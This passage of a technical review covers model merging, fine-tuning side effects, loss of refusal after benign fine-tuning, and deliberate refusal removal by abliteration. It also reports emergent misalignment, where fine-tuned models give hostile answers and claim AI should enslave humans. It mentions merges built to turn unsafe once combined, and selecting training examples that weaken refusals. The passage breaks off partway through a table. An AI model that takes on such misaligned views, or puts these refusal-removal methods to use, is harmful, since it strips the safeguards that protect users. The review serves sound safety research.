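TIES tries to stop the fine-tunes from cancelling each other out. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total, a step known as sign election. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the elected sign:

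W = W(0) + λ × (1/m) × Σ τ(i), summed over the m models that agree with the elected sign

Suppose the accounting fine-tune raised a single weight by 0.40 and the medical fine-tune lowered it by 0.10. Real changes are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. Plain averaging leaves the weight 0.15 above its base value. Under TIES with λ = 1, the two changes add up to +0.30, so the elected sign is positive. Only the accounting change has that sign, so TIES discards the medical change and moves the weight by the full +0.40. Some versions of the formula divide by all n models instead of the m that agree, which would give +0.20, but they also discard the medical change.

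Each fine-tune would normally win some of these conflicts across a whole model. If one made larger changes almost everywhere, it would win most of them, and the merged model could lose the other fine-tune's skill.

Before a merge, DARE sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it zeroes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten. SLERP interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the overall magnitude of the weights. Two fine-tunes of the same base model are usually so similar that the arc and the line almost coincide.

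### Small gains from public fine-tunes

Someone who merges models from Hugging Face has to take whatever fine-tunes other people have published. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how well that works. They took two Llama and two Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters, and twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged random selections of the fine-tunes using six methods and ran the merged models on sixteen standard tests.

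Most of the individual fine-tunes scored lower than the model they started from. Only a quarter scored higher, and the average change was a loss of 1.1 points. The table compares merges of several fine-tunes with the same starting models. Iso-C, a newer merging method, evens out the strength of the main directions in the combined weight change.

| Fine-tunes merged | Task arithmetic: share that improved | Task arithmetic: average change | TIES: average change | Iso-C: average change |
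|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points | +0.11 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.23 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | +0.18 | −1.97 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | +0.13 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, was the only one to bring reliable gains, and most of them were below one point. The more elaborate methods scored either close to the starting model or below it. The comparison is a little unfair to TIES because Hitit and colleagues, after trying several settings, applied its changes at a tenth of full strength, which limited how much the merge could gain or lose.

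Their finding that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tune is doubtful. By their own figures, nine of the twelve Qwen3-4B fine-tunes scored higher than the "best" one they compared the merges with.

A group of mostly harmful fine-tunes can still make a useful merge if their faults differ. Changes that appear in only one model shrink when the software averages them, while changes that point the same way in many models survive. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in 10,866 merges. They trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming at each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and merged them in different combinations. The average loss of a merge of k specialists followed

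L(k) = L(∞) + A / (k + b)

where L(∞) is the lowest loss that merging more specialists can approach, A is the size of the avoidable loss, and b is a small correction. The 1/k shape comes from basic statistics: when a method averages k independent changes, the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/k. If b is zero, five specialists close 80% of the gap between a single specialist and the limit, and nine close 89%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the benefit had arrived by the fifth or sixth.

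In the test of public fine-tunes, the averages for task arithmetic have almost the same shape. A curve through the results for one and twelve models, 1.21 − 2.32/k, where k is the number of models merged, predicts changes of +0.05, +0.63 and +0.82 points for two, four and six models. These are close to the measured −0.02, +0.50 and +0.74. Adding a twentieth fine-tune to a merge should therefore improve the average very little.

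Larger models in Wang and colleagues' study had a lower loss floor and less avoidable loss. The choice between plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE also mattered less with larger models and more specialists. But the study measured how well the merges predicted text, and a lower loss does not guarantee that a merge solves more problems. The specialists also all shared a training recipe, which makes them easier to merge than models picked at random from Hugging Face.

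Merging works better when the models being merged specialize in clearly different tasks. Hitit and colleagues merged mathematics and medical fine-tunes together and lost almost no performance compared with merging each group separately. Cai and colleagues quote a comparison on Qwen3-4B with specialists in five domains, where two kinds of merge averaged 61.0. A single model trained to imitate all the specialists scored 60.5, and its training took 968 GPU-hours.

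### When a merge collapses

Some merges score far below the base model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Fifteen stayed within a point of the base model or improved on it, and the other seven lost more than ten points.

One of the seven combined the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On six general tests, the base model averaged 68.0%, the coding model 64.8%, the mathematics model 61.5% and the merged model 49.5%. The merged model lost most in mathematics and coding, the skills someone would merge these models to obtain. It scored 5.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics model, and 13.4% on a programming test, compared with 59.8% for the coding model.

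Conflicting signs, the problem that TIES tries to solve, did not predict which merges would collapse. Merges with more sign conflict were actually less likely to do so. The size of the disagreement was a much better guide. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance I of the task vectors at each weight, average it over the network, and use it in the score

S = c × √(I / K)

where K is the number of models and c is the strength of the merge. If two fine-tunes move a weight by +0.001 and −0.001, their signs conflict completely but the disturbance is tiny. A high score caught five of the seven collapses and raised no false alarms. For fourteen of the merges, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before testing, and twelve were right. The two errors were both collapses that the score had passed as harmless.

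One of those errors was a merge of Qwen2.5's coding model with its instruction-tuned version. The two models are almost the same, so their variance is low. But the method applied only half of the change they share, which left the merge about halfway between the base and the coding model. It scored 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base. The likely explanation is a barrier between the base and the coding model. Qwen's developers made the coding model by continuing to pretrain the base on a large amount of code, which can move the weights much further from the base than ordinary fine-tuning does. The coding model was a parent in five of the seven collapses.

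Lee and colleagues then deliberately made a merge collapse. They continued pretraining two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. They then trained both further at five times the learning rate. Although each copy became better at predicting text in its own field, their merge fell 20.3 points below the base model.

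Their repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and keeps only the changes that stand out clearly from the disagreement. This prevented the collapse and raised the mathematics and coding merge from 49.5% to 67.8%, compared with 61.1% for TIES. But PRISM applies a change only 2.2% as large as the plain average, so the repaired model is very close to the unmerged base. It scored slightly higher than the base on programming but lost most of the mathematics model's advantage, solving 30.2% of the competition problems compared with that model's 53.6%.

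### How long to train the ingredients

People usually stop fine-tuning when the model does best on held-out examples, since further training makes it memorize the training data. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested whether that is also the best time to merge. They used LoRA to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen 3.5, up to four billion parameters, into separate specialists for mathematics, code, instruction following, other languages and safety. They saved each specialist at eight points, from a quarter to five times the usual training time, and merged the five specialists at each point.

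Plain averaging worked best with specialist models trained for less than the usual time. With the most overtrained ones, it lost 14 to 23 points on average, and up to 45 in mathematics. TIES worked best with specialists trained for 1.5 to 5 times as long as usual, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the normal stopping point. Overtraining adds many small weight changes that are specific to one specialist. Averaging keeps a fraction of each change in the merged model, while TIES discards the smallest changes and those that conflict.

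An earlier study by Horoi and colleagues found that overtraining also harmed TIES and DARE, though it used older, smaller models than Kozodoi and colleagues did, and LoRA adapters with half as many dimensions. The evidence against plain averaging of overtrained models is fairly strong because both studies agree on it. The advice to overtrain for TIES rests on one model family, and it only helps people who train the models they merge. People who download finished fine-tunes often have no record of how long the models were trained.

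### Refusal can survive while judgment disappears

Safety training can teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to judge how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging preserves both abilities. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google chat model, to rate medical requests on a four-level harm scale and another to refuse jailbreak prompts. They then merged the two with equal weight.

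| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-rating fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge: plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge: SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge: TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge: DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

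All four merges kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to rate harm. Testing only refusal would have made them look successful, although they also refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. They rated harm less accurately than guessing would, so in many cases they probably gave no usable rating, perhaps because they refused to answer.

The two fine-tunes' task vectors were almost at right angles rather than opposite, but the changes for refusal were four to five times as large in every layer. Averaging halves both sets of changes, so this ratio stays the same. Where the signs conflicted, TIES chose the refusal fine-tune's sign 73.5% of the time, just as it chose the sign of +0.40 over that of −0.10 in the example.

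The difference in size came partly from the training data, since the refusal fine-tune used 262,000 examples and the harm-rating one about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a new refusal model on 9,000 examples, which made large changes to the weights far rarer. Harm rating still did not recover under plain averaging, which suggests that size was not the whole explanation. The averaged model got 10.5% of ratings right and refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks. Only DARE with TIES shifted the merged model towards harm rating, with 20.0% of ratings correct and 29.2% of jailbreaks refused. Harm rating may be a more fragile skill than refusal. The study covers one very small model and one pair of fine-tunes, so other combinations could turn out differently.

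Refusal held up much less well when the safety specialist was merged with four others. Kozodoi and colleagues gave their merged models harmful requests, which only one of the five specialists had been trained to refuse. At four billion parameters, models made by plain averaging never refused more than 25.5% of the requests, and the rate fell to 6.0% with the most overtrained specialists. TIES reached 68.5%. Averaging five models keeps only a fifth of the safety specialist's change, while TIES can keep a large change at full strength if the other specialists changed the same weights little or not at all. Another method they tested adds a specialist only if it improves the merged model's accuracy on other tasks. The resulting models never refused more than 23% of the harmful requests, perhaps because the method sometimes left out the safety specialist.

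### Unsafe parents and safe ones

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that a single misaligned parent can make a merge unsafe even if the others are aligned. Their title, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, became a common summary of the risk. Later results suggest that this doesn't always happen. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, one parent refused almost no jailbreaks, but its merges with the other parent still refused more than four in five.

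People who choose models to merge by their test scores can easily include an unsafe one. Hitit and colleagues merged four groups of fine-tunes, each containing at least one model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. Every merge of all twelve models in a group therefore included such a model. With task arithmetic, these merges beat their starting models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the study did not test refusal.

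When all the parents are aligned, merging can leave refusal of plain harmful requests intact. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on ordinary instructions, mathematics and code, and merged the results in pairs. None of the merges gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request, which is the easiest kind to refuse. The refusal came from the chat model that both parents shared, so it was already in W(0) and the merge did not have to carry it over from one fine-tune. Kozodoi and colleagues put their safety training into one of five task vectors, where the other four could dilute it. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the results, though the models and tests also differed.

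A released chat model's refusals offer less protection if someone merges it back towards its pretrained model, which people sometimes do to make its confidence match its accuracy better. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a test of toxic language fell as the share of the pretrained model grew, in both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on questions about hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for the Qwen model. A merge may follow instructions much better than the pretrained model while refusing less than the chat model, which could make it more useful to someone with harmful aims than either parent. Averaging weights therefore does not guarantee the paper's claim that such a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download.

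Merging can also produce an unsafe model from parents that behave safely. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that someone can build models that each refuse harmful requests but stop refusing once merged.

### Merging before release

Companies also merge models during development, and Lee and colleagues cite the production models of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as an example. Merging can be part of safety training too. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless: training it on a mixture of data for all three aims, or training separate models and merging them. Merging generally balanced the aims better, and the paper's own merging method scored 2% to 5% higher than mixing the data.

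Other developers combine specialist models through further training. According to Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for DeepSeek-V4 and then used distillation, in which a new model writes answers and learns from the specialists' probabilities for each token. This takes far more computing power than averaging, but it works across different architectures and lets the new model correct mistakes in its own writing.

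A company that merges models in house can choose how long to train each one before merging, discard a merge that collapses, and repair a promising one with more training. It also tests the finished merge before release. A hobbyist usually has only the public weights and a few capability tests, and may upload the merge without testing whether it refuses harmful requests. Lee and colleagues' score takes about two minutes to calculate on an ordinary processor and would catch many collapses, but it does not measure safety behaviour. They recommend testing each merged model's safety separately before deployment.

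## Local fine-tuning: narrow gains, forgetting and safety drift

Fine-tuning trains changes into a model, while merging can only combine changes that training has already made. Fine-tuning can make a small model very good at a single job, but it can also weaken skills and refusals that the training examples don't cover.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

During fine-tuning, the model predicts the tokens of an example answer, and the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

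w(new) = w − η × g

Here g is the slope of the error for that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Full fine-tuning updates every weight this way. The software must also store the slopes, running averages of them and a more precise copy of the weights. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a 31-billion-parameter model.

LoRA needs far less memory because it leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

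W′ = W + BA

Most software also multiplies BA by a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million of its numbers. With LoRA at rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 in total, or one for every 128 in W.

The product BA still has an entry for every weight in W, so LoRA can change all of them, but not independently. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, and at rank 16, every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows. After training, people can add BA to W or share B and A as a small separate file, called an adapter, that others can attach to their own copy of the original model.

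### A small model that beat GPT-5.6 at one job

In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 model with four billion parameters narrowly beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at running a public-transport kiosk. It scored 91.32 on the benchmark's core requirements, compared with 90.63 and 90.00 for the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.4, at a very high effort setting, scored 91.37. The Qwen model takes up only 2.6 gigabytes, so a transport operator can run it on its own hardware.

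The core score leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job. The small model trailed all three OpenAI models on the composite score. All three did better on adversarial cases, and GPT-5.4 also did better on cases involving time. Some people in a busy station will try to confuse a kiosk, so the small model's lead of less than a point on the core requirements doesn't mean it would make fewer mistakes in service.

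Fine-tuned models with 9 and 27 billion parameters did no better than the fine-tuned model with four billion. The 27-billion-parameter model had been the strongest of the four sizes tested before fine-tuning, which significantly lowered its core score.

Some of a small model's gain may come from learning the expected answer format. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 87.3%, compared with 72.0% for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. But the untuned 1B model had scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had probably failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, also warns that gains on a task's own benchmark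 can overstate how much improvement carries over to new settings.

### Why new skills cost old ones

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error on the training examples but doesn't protect abilities that those examples don't use. The same weights serve many tasks, so a change that helps a model quote train fares may make it worse at French grammar. Researchers call this forgetting.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared fine-tuned models from Hugging Face with their originals, in four families with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the fine-tuned models scored between 8.5 and 13.4 points lower on average than the originals. They lost more on these tests than on tests of safety. Each average covers only four to eight models, which Han and Takahashi chose partly for their documentation. The originals' own scores were also low, from 16.9% to 51.4%,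 so some of the loss may again come from answers in the wrong format.

Mixing old kinds of data into the new examples reduces forgetting, because the training error then rises if the model gets worse at the old tasks. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues continued pretraining models on new text and found that including even 1% old text noticeably reduced forgetting. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less from the new text. People who fine-tune a downloaded model rarely have its original training data, so they have to substitute public data or answers generated by the original model.

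The training method also matters. Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that on code and mathematics, LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, causes less forgetting than training on supplied answers for a similar gain in the new skill. The model only practises answers it could already produce, so its behaviour changes less. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's.

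### Why harmless examples weaken refusal

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) described related experiments in which fine-tuned models complied with kinds of harmful requests that their training had not covered. It concluded that fine-tuning broadly removes a model's guardrails instead of teaching it new bad behaviour.

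The size of the loss depends on the model and the data. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models on harmless data. The table gives each model's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests before fine-tuning, followed by the change after fine-tuning in percentage points.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
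|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 80.3% | 78.1% | 70.1% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Code | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on mathematics data barely reduced any model's refusals, while training on code removed most of one model's refusals and almost none of another's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are not reliable evidence. Training on customer-service data can also reduce refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after training on 5,000 pairs of booking-support messages. Safety declined most when the messages contained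 personal information.

One likely reason is that refusal depends on how a reply starts, and ordinary training examples always start with an answer. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one reference model to give harmful answers and another to give safe ones, then tracked the weights of chat models as they fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The weights moved steadily towards the harmful reference and hardly at all towards the safe one.

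Early in the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, the weights changed quickly, but a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then dropped below 1.0 even as the weight changes slowed. Someone who tested refusal only early in training could therefore conclude that the data was safe.

A few training examples cause most of the harm. The same study scored each example by whether a single training step on it would move the weights towards the harmful or the safe reference. Qwen3-8B complied with 71.3% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 of the riskiest examples, and 2.6% after training on 1,000 of the safest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79.8% and 4.7%. Scores calculated on an 8-billion-parameter model also separated risky from safe examples for a 32-billion-parameter model. A company could use these scores to remove risky examples from its data, but someone who wanted to weaken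 a model's refusals could use them to select those examples.

The riskiest training examples may be harmless requests that the model would have refused by mistake. When training replaces such a refusal with a helpful answer, the model can learn to refuse less in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested this with four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, worded to provoke more or less refusal but paired with the same answers. They then rated the trained model's replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average was 1.07 after training on the version with requests the original model had refused in 6% of cases, and 2.03 after training on the version with an 88% refusal rate. Screening training data for harmful content would not catch such examples, because the requests and answers are both harmless.

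With the requests in their usual wording, the average was 1.00, no higher than before training. The table shows large losses from general instructions, but those experiments used different data and measures, and a model can stop refusing without giving much harmful help. The amount of data also matters. Qwen3-8B's final safety score fell from 3.8 with 3,000 ordinary examples to −0.3 with 50,000.

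### Mixed results in public fine-tunes

Published fine-tunes do not all become less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Safety scores often changed a lot, but a model could improve on one test and get worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, and the overall difference could be due to chance.

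Han and Takahashi's audit found different problems in different model families. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. That average includes the pretrained model from before Llama's chat training, and without it the loss is 3.1 points. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer on average than their original, but their score for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. The three AI judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the labels, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

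The safety effects of fine-tuning also vary with language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on the same harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold for some combinations of training and test language, and general ability scores did not indicate which models had changed.

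A general safety test can also miss the risk that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of answers that justified a lending decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. They also report that the refusal rate for unfair lending requests fell to zero, from only 8.3%. All the published percentages fit a test of 24 prompts. If that was its size, the model gave two fewer refusals and seven more biased justifications after fine-tuning.

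### When a model can no longer answer

Safety scores can mislead when fine-tuning has damaged a model's ability to hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The model then often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, an AI model that labels unsafe content, marked many of these replies as harmful. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. After the same model trained on mathematics problems with written solutions, the rate fell to 8.5%.

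The choice of test could even reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Harmful replies also tended to increase over the first one or two passes through the training data and then decrease, so a study that stops early may report more damage than one that trains for longer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) had already found that small changes, such as a different sampling temperature, could substantially alter the measured safety of a fine-tuned model.

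This objection accounts for some of the reported damage but not all of it. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. But when asked how to take controlled drugs from a hospital dispenser without leaving a record, it only repeated a stock sentence about regulations. Fine-tuning had made the model more willing to help with some harmful requests and unable to respond sensibly to others, and both changes lowered its refusal rate.

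### Emergent misalignment

Training on flawed answers in one narrow field can change a model's behavior in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

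The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither caused the effect, so insecure code alone cannot explain it, and deceiving the user seems to matter. The effect also differs from a loss of refusal, because the affected model still refused most plainly harmful requests but gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

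Emergent misalignment was weaker in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where about 5% of answers to the same questions were misaligned and many were incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found clearer evidence in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. As many as 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, while 99% were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. Because the training sets consisted entirely of bad advice, the results do not establish how many mistakes in a real company's records would cause it.

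*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a possible mechanism for emergent misalignment. Training on bad answers strengthened a pattern in the model's activations that also appears when it processes text by morally questionable characters. The model may therefore learn to act like the kind of character who would give such answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

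### What repairs restore

The quickest way to repair lost refusals is to give the original model extra safety training, then add part of the resulting safety task vector to the fine-tuned model. This uses the same arithmetic as merging. Other methods repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects refusal, or train the fine-tuned model to unlearn harmful answers. The table gives the best refusal rate that Seth and colleagues reported for each approach.

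| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | Safety task vector | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

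Adding the task vector takes seconds, while the other two approaches can take hours. Constrained fine-tuning also has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from the undamaged original model. Many repaired models refused more requests than their originals did, but these tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Too strong a repair can damage the model. Adding the full task vector to the medical model reduced its refusal rate to 13.5% and its exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A gentler method that treats each layer separately raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of the drop caused by fine-tuning, and left the exam score at 53.1%.

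Protecting refusal can also undo some of the gains from fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares each layer's LoRA change with the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model, and removes the parts that point too far away from that difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions from 74.1% to 69.9% at best, but made Qwen3-8B more accurate and slightly safer on mathematics problems.

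*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs refusal while quantizing the model. It adjusts the settings of 8-bit quantization so that the network's activations for harmful and harmless requests move further apart. Across five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, this reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 37.3% to 7.6%, with a loss of less than one point on the task. Four of the five training sets had contained harmful examples. The version trained on clean data started at only 3.1% and fell to 0.8%, so the average is weak evidence about repairing the effects of harmless data.

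Restoring refusal does not bring back forgotten skills. Han and Takahashi made one small patch for each model family and applied it to public fine-tunes without retraining them. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, safety rose by 8.5 points, more than the fine-tunes had lost, but knowledge and reasoning did not recover at all. In fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, while the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. A patch that works on average can also harm a particular model. Three of the eight Llama fine-tunes scored lower overall with the patch than without it.

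## Removing refusal on purpose: the side effects

Quantization, merging and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, but some people remove it on purpose. They either fine-tune the model to stop refusing or edit its weights directly, a method called abliteration. The modified models are shared under labels such as "uncensored", and much of their appeal comes from the idea that they are the same as the original except that they don't refuse.

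### The refusal direction

A network's activations at a given layer are a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one direction in that space. Suppressing activity along it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights. The edited models seemed to keep their general ability, but they scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

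A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and found that they had different directions but shared a common core. An edit aimed at safety refusals might therefore also make a model less likely to refuse tasks it can't do. Recognizing harm is partly separate from refusing. According to research summarized in *Minionese* (2026), a model can still internally represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

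### Small losses on exams, larger ones in long reasoning

Removing refusal does little harm to scores on most standard tests. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 42 edited copies of ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each copy's average score across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming was between 4.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher than its original's. Differences of one or two points are within the noise. Of the 42 copies, 41 also refused significantly fewer harmless requests, a benefit many users want.

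Some losses were much larger than these averages. One copy of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on a programming test. A modified edit of Gemma-4-31B, which Young tested separately, removed more refusals but lowered its score on another programming test by 53.0 points. The 42 copies still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals. Removing refusal more fully might lower scores more, though public releases of two of the newer models refused far less than Young's copies and still lost little on the five tests.

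The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. An abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads scores 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original. On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, it scores 34.5%, compared with 40.3%. The copy may be more likely to choose answers that match popular beliefs, or the questions may cover subjects that the original handled more cautiously.

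Reasoning models seem to lose more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed refusal from four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and compared their scores before and after on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (hard reasoning problems). Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5–30% of the original score, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%. If the edit had no effect and the scores moved independently, ten or more would fall only about 2% of the time.

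The edited models also failed more often to finish their reasoning within the length limit. On harmful requests, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 2.6% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 2.4% to 4.1% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With another version of the edit, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish in 39.9% of cases, and some of its reasoning repeated endlessly or turned into gibberish.

Errors add up over a long chain of reasoning as they do over an agent's tool calls, so a short test can miss this damage. If an edit raised the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 0.2% to 0.5%, accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points on a one-step question, but from 90% to 78% over 50 steps. The software computes the MMLU and TruthfulQA scores for Qwen3.5-27B only by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model writes nothing.

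Test length may be only part of the explanation. Young selected edits that stayed close to the original model, while Yamaguchi and colleagues prioritized removing refusal, so their edits may have been rougher. Young's results still support looking beyond the start of a reply. Changes in first-token probabilities did not predict lost capability, while changes over whole answers predicted it moderately well.

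### Different decisions where nothing was refused

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for side effects in a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Two original models and their abliterated copies played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 18 weeks, they had to bet on whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, state their confidence and write a sentence arguing against their own decision. Each model made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The originals made half of these and never refused. No model did better than chance, so a consistent difference between an original and its copy reflects inclination rather than skill.

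| Change after abliteration | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
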